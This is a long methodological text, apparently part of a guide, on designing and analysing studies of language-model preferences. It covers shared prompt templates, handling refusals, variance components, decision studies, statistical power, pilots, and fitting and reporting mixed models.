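The subtraction that gave 2.16 assumed that both models had the same templates. Some evaluation researchers object that a common template may suit one model better than another and recommend tuning the prompt to each model first. Benchmark results support them. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that model rankings after tuning correlated only weakly with the rankings from default prompts (average tau below 0.5). In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), better-structured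 prompts raised scores by 6% on average and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), tuning let Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtake two models on chess puzzles.

The size of the interaction varies, though. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) finds that the choice among three prompting strategies, including its interaction with the model, contributed little variance relative to other sources. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares six models' scores with a gold standard under 58 prompts. The prompts that worked best for one model were only weakly related to those that worked best for most others, but the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. Much of the interaction came from a few prompts; one model, for example,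 did far better with four prompts than with the rest.

Tuning the prompt makes sense for benchmarks, where a prompt that produces more right answers shows more of what the model can do. Preferences have no right answer to tune toward. Choosing the template that produces a model's highest ratings measures how high a prompt can push them, and choosing the one that shows the clearest preferences selects for strong results. Tuning the prompt for only one model also distorts a comparison. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that turn text into numerical representations, gave one model its best prompt and left the others on their defaults, and the rankings changed meaningfully.

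Separate templates also reduce precision. If A and B rate the same 50 items but each has its own five templates, the template and item-by-template effects common to both models no longer cancel. The standard error of the difference between their averages rises from 2.16 to 3.0, eliminating about two thirds of the benefit of the shared design.

For preferences, then, a common set of templates is the better default, provided the set is varied and doesn't come from one of the models being compared. If A wrote the paraphrases, or the researcher refined them until A answered sensibly, the templates may systematically suit A, and adding more from the same source won't fix that. Gringras built his evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models he tested, so he repeated the main analysis without it. The average loss from map-reduce fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

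Adapting the answer format is more defensible. If B can't produce a bare number but answers reliably when it can write a sentence first, the researcher can let both models do that. Changing the format only for B would mix the effect of the format with any difference in preferences.

Li and colleagues propose drawing a new random setting for each item to reduce the influence of any single template. In the illustrative study, the researcher could use 50 templates instead of 5 and give each item its own selection of five, with the same selection for both models. Each model still gives 500 answers, but the model-by-template contribution falls from 6/5 to 6/50, so the standard error falls from 2.16 to 1.58. Two items no longer share all their templates, so template effects don't cancel exactly when we compare tasks, but the regression can estimate and remove most of them.

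### When one model refuses more often

Giving two models the same items and templates helps to compare them only if both answer. In Hung's study, the unusable answers came mainly from three of the eight models, including Claude. The share of usable answers also depended on the question, at 71.9% when the instrument asked for an exchange rate and 92.3% when it described costs in words. Hung's method needed a complete table, so he dropped all three models, and the percentages from that analysis describe only the five that answered most often.

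Refusals can make two models appear to differ when their average ratings are the same. Suppose A and B have the same average over all tasks and rate tasks with a standard deviation of 10, but B refuses the 20% of tasks that it would rate lowest. B's average over the tasks it answers is then 3.5 points too high, which is more than one and a half standard errors in the shared design. Comparing the models only on the tasks that both rated removes most of this error. If 70% of the item variance is common to the models, A's average on those tasks is 2.45 points higher than its average on all tasks, so B still appears to rate tasks 1.05 points higher than A. The remaining error arises because B refuses tasks that it dislikes more than A does, and these are the tasks that distinguish their preferences.

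Asking again doesn't always recover the missing answer. When a model refused to rate a word, Kriegmair and Wulff resubmitted the prompt with added text that described a scientific context or asked the model to play a role. This left fewer than 3% of the ratings missing on any scale. The method is reasonable when refusals are rare, but the refused words get a different prompt template from the others. If model B refuses a third of the tasks, the added text becomes part of the measured difference between B and A.

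It is better to analyze refusals as a separate outcome. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this for questionnaires in Chinese and English. It compares scores only where a model gave a valid answer in both languages, and separately tests whether one language produced more unscorable answers. Comparing two models this way requires one regression for the ratings and a logistic regression, with the same items and templates, for whether the model answered. The clearest difference between the models may appear in the second regression. A refusal to write propaganda, for instance, may show a stronger preference than a rating of 2, but it may also come from a trained rule unrelated to the model's other choices.

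Neutral answers can similarly hide a preference when models choose between two options. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, A picks the sonnet 60 times and the ledger 40 times, while B picks the sonnet 12 times, the ledger 3 times and "no preference" 85 times. A chose the sonnet five times as often, but when B did choose, it picked the sonnet 80% of the time, compared with 60% for A. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning et al., 2026) found this pattern in tests of social bias. Given a neutral option, models made fewer definite choices, but those choices were still highly skewed toward particular groups. A high rate of neutral answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preference.

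How researchers score failed answers can change the direction of a small difference. In Gringras's multiple-choice data, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's direct responses and 3.4% of its responses inside a scaffold called ReAct. When he counted these failures as unsafe, ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points. When he dropped them, ReAct raised it by 0.6 points. With ratings, a researcher can do a similar check by running the comparison twice, first with every refused task set to the lowest rating and then with every one set to the highest. If A and B keep the same order both times, the refusals didn't determine that order.

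## How many templates, items and samples does a study need?

The standard error of 2.16 for the difference between two models came from dividing each variance component by the number of levels that the design averages over. A decision study does the same arithmetic for designs that nobody has run. For one model's average rating, with I items, T templates and S samples per cell, the variance is

item/I + template/T + item-by-template/(I × T) + noise/(I × T × S)

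This version treats both items and templates as samples from larger populations. If the claim is only about the items in the study, the first term drops out.

### Five ways to spend 500 answers

The table applies the formula to the illustrative study, whose variance components are 100 for items, 16 for templates, 60 for item-by-template and 224 for noise. Every design uses 500 answers.

| Items | Templates | Samples per cell | Item | Template | Item-by-template | Noise | Standard error |
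|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 16.00 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 4.43 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 3.32 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 2.43 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 2.04 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 16.00 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 4.09 |

The noise column is constant because noise depends on the total number of answers, I × T × S, which is the same in every row. Spreading those answers over more templates therefore leaves the noise unchanged and shrinks both terms that contain T. Repeated samples shrink only the noise, which is already the smallest term in the first row.

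A researcher who runs the first design and calculates the standard error with the usual formula, the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number, gets √(384/500), or 0.88. The correct standard error is five times as large. The calculation uses a variance of 384 instead of the total of 400 because the variance between templates, 16, can't be estimated from a single template.

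With one sample per cell, the best split makes the item and template contributions equal, so the ratio of items to templates should match the ratio of item variance to template variance. Here that ratio is about six, so the design with 50 items and 10 templates is close to the optimum.

The design doesn't have to be fully crossed. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) spread a small number of answers over a grid of templates and benchmark questions, so that each template and each question received about the same number. On MMLU, they estimated how accuracy varies across 100 templates using as many answers as two runs of the benchmark with one template. In the illustrative study, 100 templates with five items each, arranged so that every item meets 10 templates, would give a variance of 100/50 + 16/100 + 284/500 = 2.73 and a standard error of 1.65.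 Their regression has an effect for each template and each question but no interaction between the two, which is acceptable for estimating an overall average. For preferences, that interaction reorders the tasks, so a researcher who copies the sampling scheme should add it to the regression.

### When templates are scarce or costly

Templates cost more than answers because someone has to write each one and check that it asks the same question as the others. In the illustrative study with 50 items, a second sample per cell is worthwhile only if a template costs at least as much as about 384 answers. That is $1.92 at half a cent per answer, the price *The Dice Roll Method* assumes. Having a person read each template carefully costs more than this, which weakens the case for one sample per cell, but the gain from taking more is small. If a template costs $10, three samples per cell is best,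 and it lowers the standard error by less than 5% compared with one sample for the same money.

Sometimes a study can't add templates, because a questionnaire has only four published wordings or a language has only one available translator. With four templates, the standard error can't fall below 2 points (√(16/4)), and extra answers should go to new items first. If those four wordings are the only ones anyone will ever use, template is a fixed effect and this lower limit disappears.

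### More answers can make the interval worse

If a researcher uses one template, takes one sample per item and reports the usual 95% interval, that interval contains the model's true average over all templates about 74% of the time with 50 items, 48% with 200 and 24% with 1,000. Adding items improves the estimate slightly, but it also narrows the interval around the average for that one template.

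Messing found the same pattern in real data, although these were AI judges' scores and benchmark answers rather than preferences. In one test, AI judges scored pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. The usual interval, based on one judge and one prompt, had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, it contained the average over all three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time. Intervals that included the variance from judges and prompts kept coverage at or above 95%. In his safety and political ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

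The mistake can be even larger when the interval reflects only variation between repeated runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows intervals based on reruns of the same 89 tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing recalculated them to include differences between tasks and between harnesses (the programs that run the model), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

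A study closer to preferences shows that a careful sample-size analysis can miss the main source of uncertainty. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 to +50. They simulated 30 participants per condition, each an independent series of calls. To check that 30 was enough, they resampled participants and trials from an earlier dataset with 60. Using the full dataset instead of 30 participants would have reduced the standard errors by a median of only 0.5% of the estimated value.

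The check did not resample wordings or formats, which mattered far more. For the two models tested in every format, ten times as much money multiplied the fitted rating by about 1.5 when each outcome had its own prompt and by 7 to 10 when all the outcomes appeared in one prompt. This comparison changes the format rather than paraphrasing the prompt, so it overstates the effect of wording alone. Still, doubling the number of simulated participants would have revealed almost nothing about the effect of format.

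Messing also compared the cost and precision of 360 designs for the safety benchmark with a baseline of 141 items, one prompt, one judge and one sample. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight samples cost 120 times as much as the baseline and cut the error by only another 5%. Most of the 49% reduction came from the extra judges, which a study of ratings or forced choices doesn't need, so a reduction that large should not be expected there. The small gain from the full design is more likely to carry over, because taking eight samples per cell reduces only noise.

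MMLU has no judges and is a better parallel. Messing compared three ways to use the same number of calls. The first asked each question three times. The second asked as many questions as possible once, with a single prompt. The third followed a decision study, adding new questions until all 200 were used and then adding new prompts. The first method produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the third. With more calls, the second method ran out of questions and could not improve, and it had twice the error of the third.

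### Designing for a ranking

The average rating is often the least interesting quantity in a preference study because response bias affects it directly. If the aim is to rank tasks, the template main effect cancels, and the relevant figure is the generalizability coefficient,

item / (item + item-by-template/T + noise/(T × S))

In the illustrative study, one template with ten samples gives 0.55. Even unlimited samples would give only 100/160, or 0.625, because part of the ranking is specific to that template's wording. Ten templates with one sample each give 0.78. Reaching 0.80 takes 12 templates with one sample each or seven with two, which is 12 or 14 answers per task. Because these totals are similar, a researcher who finds templates hard to write can reasonably choose seven.

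Hung did this calculation for a real set of preferences. His design, with five instruments and five samples from each, gave a coefficient of 0.348. Taking ten samples from each instrument would raise it only to 0.378, while using ten instruments with five samples each would raise it to 0.516. Twenty instruments with one sample each would also reach 0.516, with fewer answers than the original study used. To reach 0.80 with five samples from each instrument, he would need about 38 instruments.

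That projection assumes that each new instrument differs from the old ones as much as they differ from each other. Two of the five, the forced choice and the model's prediction of its own choice, were nearly the same instrument. Averaged over models, their scores correlated at 0.99, while the forced choice correlated at −0.29 with a test that described costs in words. Another variation on forced choice would raise the number of instruments but add little new evidence.

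*The Dice Roll Method* offers a rule for repeated samples. If "cell variance" is the variance between the long-run averages of the things being compared, a coefficient of 0.80 requires

samples = 4 × noise variance / cell variance

The coefficient cell/(cell + noise/S) reaches 0.8 when the number of samples, S, is 4 × noise/cell. The data here are counts of the brands named in each answer, which are related to preference but don't show which brands a model favors. Across 250 different questions put to three models, the coefficient was 0.84 with one sample and 0.96 with five. For five versions of one question about gifts, put to Gemini, it was 0.27 with five samples (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52). The rule suggests 56 samples in that case, with an interval from 19 to infinity.

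Different questions get very different numbers of brands, so one sample is enough to tell them apart. Five versions of one question get similar numbers, so any differences between them can't be distinguished from noise. A universal minimum number of samples therefore makes little sense. The first version of Żatuchin's paper proposed fixed tiers of reliability at 5, 10 and 15 samples. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that the underlying variance components came from synthetic data, which a notebook had generated in place of the study's files.

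The rule also can't show whether a result holds in other wordings. For tasks rated in one template of the illustrative study, the cell variance is 160 (item plus item-by-template), and the rule gives six samples. They would rank the tasks reliably for that template, but the coefficient for the ranking across templates would be 100/(160 + 224/6), or 0.51.

### Power for comparing two models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave an early sample-size formula for comparing two language models on a benchmark. It treats the questions as a random sample, and the number required is

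n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, σ² is each model's sampling noise, and K is the number of samples per question. The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. With no sampling noise, ω² = 1/9 and a difference of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 969 questions, and Miller concluded that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, his example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, which makes ω² 1/12 and reduces the answer to 727 questions. In a second example with about 200 questions, increasing the samples per question from one to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

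The formula has no term for templates, which is a serious omission for preferences. For the illustrative study with one template and one sample, it gives 172 items as enough to detect a 5-point difference between two models with 80% power. The actual power for a claim about all templates is about 25%. If the models' averages over templates were identical, a test using the formula's standard error would still be significant 37% of the time.

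Including the model-by-template interaction gives more realistic results. The next table uses the variance of a difference from the comparison of models, with 50 items, the same templates for both models, and a true difference of 5 points.

| Templates | Samples per cell | Answers per model | Standard error | Power, normal approximation | Power with estimated variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
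| 1 | 10 | 500 | 3.86 | 25% | no valid test |
| 5 | 2 | 500 | 2.16 | 64% | 51% |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 1.84 | 78% | 73% |
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.71 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.51 | 91% | 90% |

The normal approximation assumes a known standard error. In practice, researchers must estimate it from the data, and five templates give a poor estimate. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard correction, gives this design about seven degrees of freedom, so the estimated difference must be 2.36 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With 20 templates the threshold is 2.02, and the correction hardly matters. A single template provides no information about how the difference between the models changes with the wording, so no test can support a claim about templates in general.

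Templates are less important if the question is about tastes. In the earlier comparison of creative and administrative tasks, the standard error was 3.0 with five templates and two samples. If model A's preference for creative tasks is 5 points stronger than model B's, the power is 38%. Using ten templates with one sample raises the power only to about 40%, because the model-by-template effects had already canceled. Using 100 items, five templates and one sample raises it to 51% for the same 500 answers. (These figures use the normal approximation and assume, as before, that no wording favors creative tasks more in one model than in the other.)

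### The ceiling on power

Using the same few items throughout an experiment limits its power, whereas in an ordinary experiment adding participants eventually makes any real effect detectable. With 10 items, the model-by-item interaction alone leaves a standard error of √(2 × 30/10) = 2.45 in the illustrative comparison. Power for a 5-point difference between averages then can't exceed 53%, no matter how many templates and samples the researcher adds. Similarly, five templates limit power to about two thirds, even with unlimited items and samples, once we allow for estimating the variance.

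Psychologists worked this out for experiments with people and stimuli. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, argued that conventional power analysis gives wrong answers for these because it ignores variation between stimuli, and presented methods that include it. *Power contours* (2019) states that the variance between items and the number of items cap power even with infinitely many participants. In one case simulated in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), an experiment with 20 items had less than 60% power even with 96 participants. Adding items often raised power more than adding participants did.

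*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that if an analysis ignores the variation between stimuli, its false positive rate can rise toward 100% as the number of participants grows. In a language model study, repeated samples take the place of participants, and they are much easier to collect.

### Simulation for yes/no answers and choices

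No simple formula gives the power of a logistic mixed model, because the sampling noise depends on the choice probabilities. A pair of tasks with a 95% choice probability needs about five times as many samples as a pair at 50% to estimate its log-odds equally precisely, and in many of the 95% pairs the model will choose the same task in every sample.

Researchers can estimate a study's power by simulation. They choose a true effect and a variance for each random effect on the log-odds scale, draw a set of items and templates, and generate the choices that those values imply. They then fit the regression planned for the real data, record whether it detects the effect, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The share of runs that detect the effect estimates the power. Repeating the simulation with the true effect set to zero shows whether the false positive rate is really 5%.

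A simulation includes only the variation its designer builds into it. *The Dice Roll Method* reports two simulations of the same large effect. In the first, each test pooled eight prompts and three models, and the procedure as described had no term for an effect that varies between prompts. Five samples per cell were enough to detect the effect almost every time. In the second, a rank-based test compared two conditions for one model and one prompt at a time. Power was 15% to 19% with five samples, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 samples. Part of the gap comes from the pooled test having 24 times as many answers. But a researcher who planned a study from the first simulation would also be assuming that the effect is equally strong for every prompt and model.

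In simulations by Moineddin and colleagues, cited in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017), even a very simple logistic mixed model needed at least 50 clusters of 50 observations to give reliable estimates. If the templates are the clusters, a study would need at least 50 templates, the number that Blumer and colleagues used.

### What a pilot can estimate

All these calculations need variance components, which usually come from a pilot study. The template component is the hardest to estimate because its precision depends on the number of templates and not on the number of answers. If template effects are normally distributed, and the pilot has so many items and samples that other errors are negligible, the 95% interval for the template variance is the estimate multiplied by these factors:

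| Templates in the pilot | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 1.6 |

A variance estimate of 16 from a pilot with five templates is compatible with a true variance from about 6 to 132. For a planned study with 50 items, 10 templates and one sample per cell, the predicted standard error could be between 1.8 and 4.0. If the pilot had 20 templates, the range for the variance would narrow to between 9 and 34.

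Published projections rarely show this uncertainty. Gringras predicted that testing eight scaffolds on 12 benchmarks, instead of four scaffolds on four benchmarks, would raise the generalizability coefficient for a model's safety score from 0.251 to 0.51. The interval around 0.251 ran from 0 to 0.879, so the 0.51 is at least as uncertain. Hung's figure of 38 instruments is also uncertain. A rough interval based on his mean squares, assuming normal effects, runs from about 14 to more than 500. His conclusion that new instruments help more than new samples is much more certain than the figure of 38.

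Messing's simulations support that distinction. When he generated data from his own model, the decision study identified the single most useful change every time. A small pilot on another dataset led to the same general advice as a run eight times as large. The simulations were a favorable test because their data mostly followed the regression's assumptions. When he broke those assumptions, the bias was at most 9%.

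An earlier version of Żatuchin's study of how chatbots describe companies in eight languages used a decision study to recommend how to divide a budget among samples, prompts, providers and languages. Żatuchin later withdrew this advice. The decision study relied on only three prompts, which were different tasks rather than paraphrases, and extrapolated to designs with more prompts. It also averaged over query blocks of unequal size and gave no intervals.

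The main study can often use one sample per cell, but the pilot needs at least two to separate the interaction variance from the noise variance. The sum of the two variances, 284 in the illustrative study, is enough to predict the precision of other designs with one sample per cell, but not to determine whether repeated samples would help.

A pilot with 20 items, 20 templates and two samples per cell takes 800 answers and costs about $4 at half a cent per answer. In the illustrative study, it would estimate the noise variance as 224 with a standard error of 16, the interaction as 60 with a standard error of 15, and the template component as 16 with a standard error of 8. Using the same 800 answers for 16 items, five templates and ten samples would nearly double the template component's standard error, to 15. The estimates apply to the model and the kind of template in the pilot, and Messing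 recommends piloting across the factors that will actually vary in use.

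## How should the fitted model be checked and reported?

Suppose the researcher runs the design that reached 80% power in the last section. Models A and B rate the same 50 tasks in the same 10 templates, with two samples per cell, which gives 2,000 answers. A's average rating is 55 and B's is 50.

### The formula and what it returns

The lme4 formula from the comparison of two models also fits this study:

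`rating ~ model + (1 | item) + (1 | template) + (1 | item:template) + (1 | model:item) + (1 | model:template) + (1 | model:item:template)`

To keep the numbers familiar, suppose the program returns exactly the components of the illustrative study.

| Term | What it estimates | Levels | Component | 95% interval | Share of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| item | appeal of a task to both models | 50 | 70 | 39–123 | 17.5% |
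| template | shift that a wording causes in all ratings | 10 | 10 | 0–45 | 2.5% |
| item:template | shift for one task in one wording, common to both models | 500 | 40 | 24–57 | 10% |
| model:item | one model's own taste for a task | 100 | 30 | 17–54 | 7.5% |
| model:template | shift that a wording causes in all of one model's ratings | 20 | 6 | 1–26 | 1.5% |
| model:item:template | shift for one model, one task and one wording | 1,000 | 20 | 1–41 | 5% |
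| residual | chance variation between answers to the same prompt | – | 224 | 206–245 | 56% |

The intervals are approximate, computed from the mean squares assuming normal effects. The `model` coefficient is the 5-point difference, with a standard error of 1.71 and a 95% interval from 1.4 to 8.6.

Small changes to the formula can alter its meaning without causing an error. As Bates and colleagues explain in their paper on lme4, `(1 | item/template)` is shorthand for `(1 | item) + (1 | item:template)`. This treats templates as nested in items and has no term for a template effect shared by all items, so that effect ends up in the interaction. Similarly, if A and B had different wordings but both sets were numbered 1 to 10, the program would treat the first template in each set as the same one.

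With one sample per cell, the researcher has to leave out the highest-order random interaction because it can't be separated from the residual noise. Uppadhyay and colleagues left out the three-way term for this reason, since they had only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language.

For yes/no answers, lme4's `glmer` function takes the same terms, but its output has no residual row. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) fits such a model to accuracy data, not preference data, predicting whether language models solve math problems. Its random effects include one for each combination of model and language. Comparing the variance of these model-language effects before and after adding features such as a language's resources shows how much of it those features explain.

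A Bayesian fit can use the same formula as a maximum likelihood fit. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a conference talk (Kuhn and Couch, 2025), uses `score ~ LLM + (1 | id)` for both, with the R package brms for the Bayesian fit. The talk's code sets a prior for the cutpoints but none for the spread among questions, so brms uses its default. The default is harmless for comparing the models, since the two methods gave nearly the same estimates. A variance decomposition with ten templates depends more on the prior for the spread, so the researcher should choose and report it. For ratings from 0 to 100, a half-normal prior with a scale of 10 points on each standard deviation would be reasonable.

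### Zeros and warnings

A fit is singular when the best estimate of a variance is exactly zero, or when the estimated correlation between two random effects is exactly 1 or −1. With five templates instead of ten, the shared template component in this study would be estimated as zero about 16% of the time, even though its true value is 10.

*Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (2024), a simulation study of trials that randomize whole groups, considers either keeping the fitted estimates or refitting a simpler model when a variance component is estimated as zero. For a single random intercept the choice makes no difference, because a term with zero variance adds nothing to the fit. However, it is a mistake to conclude from a zero estimate that the true variance is zero. If the model-by-template component were estimated as zero here, the standard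 error of the difference would fall from 1.71 to 1.31. A Bayesian fit to the same data, with a flat prior on the component's standard deviation, would put the median of that standard deviation near 0.8 points and leave a 5% chance that it is above 2.3. The table should therefore still include the component, with its zero estimate and interval.

Non-convergence is a different problem, and the first remedy is to try another optimization algorithm. When Żatuchin left out the Czech answers, the first algorithm failed to converge but a second succeeded, and the paper reports both attempts. An independent rerun also showed warnings, suppressed in the original script, that variances were near the edge of their range.

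If a second algorithm doesn't help, the formula may be too complex for the data. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) notes that a variance near zero often prevents convergence, but only a converged fit can show that the variance is near zero. It recommends Bayesian models, citing simulations in which they were up to 82 times more likely to converge. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that weak priors can't make up for thin data. Both can be right, because a prior can help a model converge while largely determining the estimates.

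A model can be too complex for its data even if it fits without warnings. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with 56 people and 32 items. The full model had 72 variances and covariances for the random effects. It converged after 39,004 iterations, and no variance was near zero, but the estimated random effects varied in only four of eight possible directions for people and five of eight for items.

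### Testing a variance at the edge of its range

To test whether a component is needed, researchers usually fit the model with and without it and compare the likelihoods. The p-value from the standard table is too large, because a variance can't be negative. When the true variance is zero, the estimate is also zero about half the time, and the two fits are then identical. The standard correction for one component is to halve the p-value. A test statistic of 2.9 gives 0.089 before the correction and 0.044 after. With few levels, a better test is to simulate data sets from the model without the component and see how often they produce a statistic as large as the real one.

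The correction matters more when a researcher drops several components at once. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues removed nine variance components from the experiment above and reported no significant loss of fit (p = 0.27). If the nine estimates were independent, the corrected p-value would be about 0.05, so the case for removing them was much weaker than it looked. The conclusions about the experimental conditions were the same in every version of the model. The researchers also warn that dropping a term does not show that its variance is zero.

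### Uneven noise and piled-up answers

The formula has one noise variance for both models. If A's noise variance is 100 and B's is 348, the program reports the average, 224. The standard error of the difference between overall averages is still correct in a balanced design, but the variance shares are wrong. The table attributes 56% of the variance of one answer to noise for both models, when the correct share is 36% for A and 66% for B. Predictions for single tasks shrink too much for A and too little for B. Noise can also differ by item. In Messing's safety judgments, the variance between repeated calls was 0.001 for requests about specialized advice and 0.033 for requests about sex crimes.

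The `lmer` function can't estimate a separate noise variance for each language model. The researcher can fit each language model's data separately, or use brms and add `sigma ~ model`.

Answers that pile up on one value need a different kind of regression. Researchers can quickly check for this problem by simulating ratings from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. If the average is 85 and the total standard deviation is 20, a normal model predicts that 23% of ratings will exceed 100. An ordinal model suits ratings bunched at the top better. For scores that are mostly zero, like Żatuchin's, researchers can use a logistic regression for whether the score is zero and a second regression for the nonzero scores.

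### Resampling and leaving levels out

In a parametric bootstrap, the researcher simulates new data from the fitted model, refits the model to them, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the estimates is the percentile interval. When a variance is estimated from few levels, this interval is too low. For the model-by-template component it would run from 0 to about 16, compared with 1 to 26 in the table. With ten levels, the interval contains the true variance only about 89% of the time, even if there is no other source of error, and when it misses, it is nearly always too low. The parametric bootstrap also carries over every wrong assumption in the regression.

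A cluster bootstrap draws whole templates with replacement from the real data, so it does not assume normally distributed effects. It needs many templates, though, because five allow only 126 different resamples, and a typical resample contains three or four distinct templates.

Duplicates cause a subtler error, which Priest found in the preregistered analysis of bank complaints. Some measures in that analysis subtract an estimate of noise. When a complaint is drawn twice, the same noise is counted twice, so it averages out less than it would across different complaints, and the correct amount to subtract is about twice as large. The registered code subtracted too little. Priest published both the registered and corrected versions, and no conclusion changed.

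A leave-one-level-out check shows whether a result depends on one template, item or model. When Messing dropped each of three AI judges in turn, judge-related terms accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, compared with 73% with all three judges. Some level will always be the most influential, and dropping the most extreme of ten templates typically lowers the estimated variance by about 30% even when the effects are normally distributed. When Żatuchin dropped English, the variance between languages fell by 93%.

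### Is a mixed model necessary?

A researcher who wants only the 5-point difference can use a simpler method to measure its uncertainty, which is to subtract B's average from A's within each template and run an ordinary t-test on the ten differences. In this study their standard deviation would be 4.2, so the standard error is 1.31 and the 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 8.0. The test assumes that the ten differences are independent and roughly normal. It remains valid if single answers pile up on one value or B is noisier than A.

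That interval applies to these 50 tasks in any template, since every template used the same tasks. Clustered standard errors can extend the claim to other tasks. Miller takes the usual squared standard error and adds a term for how much answers in the same cluster vary together. On benchmark scores from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, where several questions share a passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, where each math question appears in many languages. Miller's formula allows one kind of cluster. For two kinds, the researcher adds the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by item and subtracts the variance clustered by cell. Here the variance is 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.53 = 2.93, so the standard error is 1.71, the same as the mixed model's.

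For an average, or a difference between two averages, the simple analysis loses nothing in a balanced study and is less vulnerable to wrong assumptions. Lin likewise recommends aggregating when the researcher is interested in the summary of each cluster. Kuhn and Couch call Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because established regression models already cover more kinds of outcome and design. NIST adds that mixed models provide some ways to check their own assumptions, and their estimates for individual questions can reveal faulty questions.

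Clustered standard errors don't divide the variance into components, so you can't use them to estimate how much results vary by template or to predict the precision of another design. The spread of the ten template differences, 4.2 points, overstates how much wording affects the comparison because it includes sampling noise. The true figure here is 3.5 points (√12).

They also fail when there are few templates. Miller's fictional results table has 250 to 1,045 clusters per benchmark. With his formula and the usual cutoff of 1.96, the false positive rate would be about 15% with five templates, 10% with ten and 7% with 20, instead of 5%. Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses in such cases. The t-test on template differences has the right error rate if those differences are normally distributed, but its intervals are wide with only five templates. It is sensible to run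 the t-test first and then the mixed model, and to look for a mistake if they give very different answers to the same question.

### What to report

The component table needs a second table beside it, which explains what the numbers refer to. The entries for the illustrative study might be:

| Entry | Illustrative study |
|---|---|
| Estimand | A's average rating minus B's, for tasks like these 50, in any paraphrase of the question, at temperature 1 |
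| Templates | 10; two people wrote them, and a third removed any that changed the question before the study began |
| Levels | 2 named models, 50 items, 10 templates, 2 samples per cell; no refusals |
| Result | 55.0 and 50.0; difference 5.0 (95% interval 1.4 to 8.6) |
| Spread across templates | difference from −1 to 11; A higher in 9 of 10 |
| Leaving out one template | difference from 4.3 to 5.7 |
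| Denominator of the shares | 400, the variance of one answer to a new task in a new template, excluding the fixed gap between A and B |
| Software | lme4, REML; no warnings |

Many readers will look only at the result row, so the spread should go directly beneath it. The denominator for the variance shares needs its own row because noise is 56% of the variance of one answer but only 15% of the variance of the estimated difference.

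### Calling a component negligible

A researcher who wants to report that wording made no difference should decide, before seeing the results, how small a difference must be to count as negligible. A significance test alone can't support or refute the claim, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, and a statistically significant effect can be too small to matter, as Messing found for three-way interactions. Priest chose the bounds for "small" gaps after seeing the main results, and therefore treats them only as descriptive benchmarks.

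The threshold should be based on a practical consequence. Suppose the researcher considers wording negligible if fewer than 1% of templates would reverse a 5-point difference between two models. The model-by-template variance must then be below 2.3. The estimate of 6 is above this threshold, and at that value about 7% of templates would reverse the difference.

The rule should also apply to the upper end of the interval, not just the estimate. For example, Singh and colleagues set a limit for their characters of 15% of the residual standard deviation. With only four characters, the estimate would have had to be about 4% for the whole interval to fall below that limit. In the illustrative study, even if the estimated variance were 1, the researcher would need nearly 100 templates, with 50 items and two samples per cell, to show that the true value is below 2.3.
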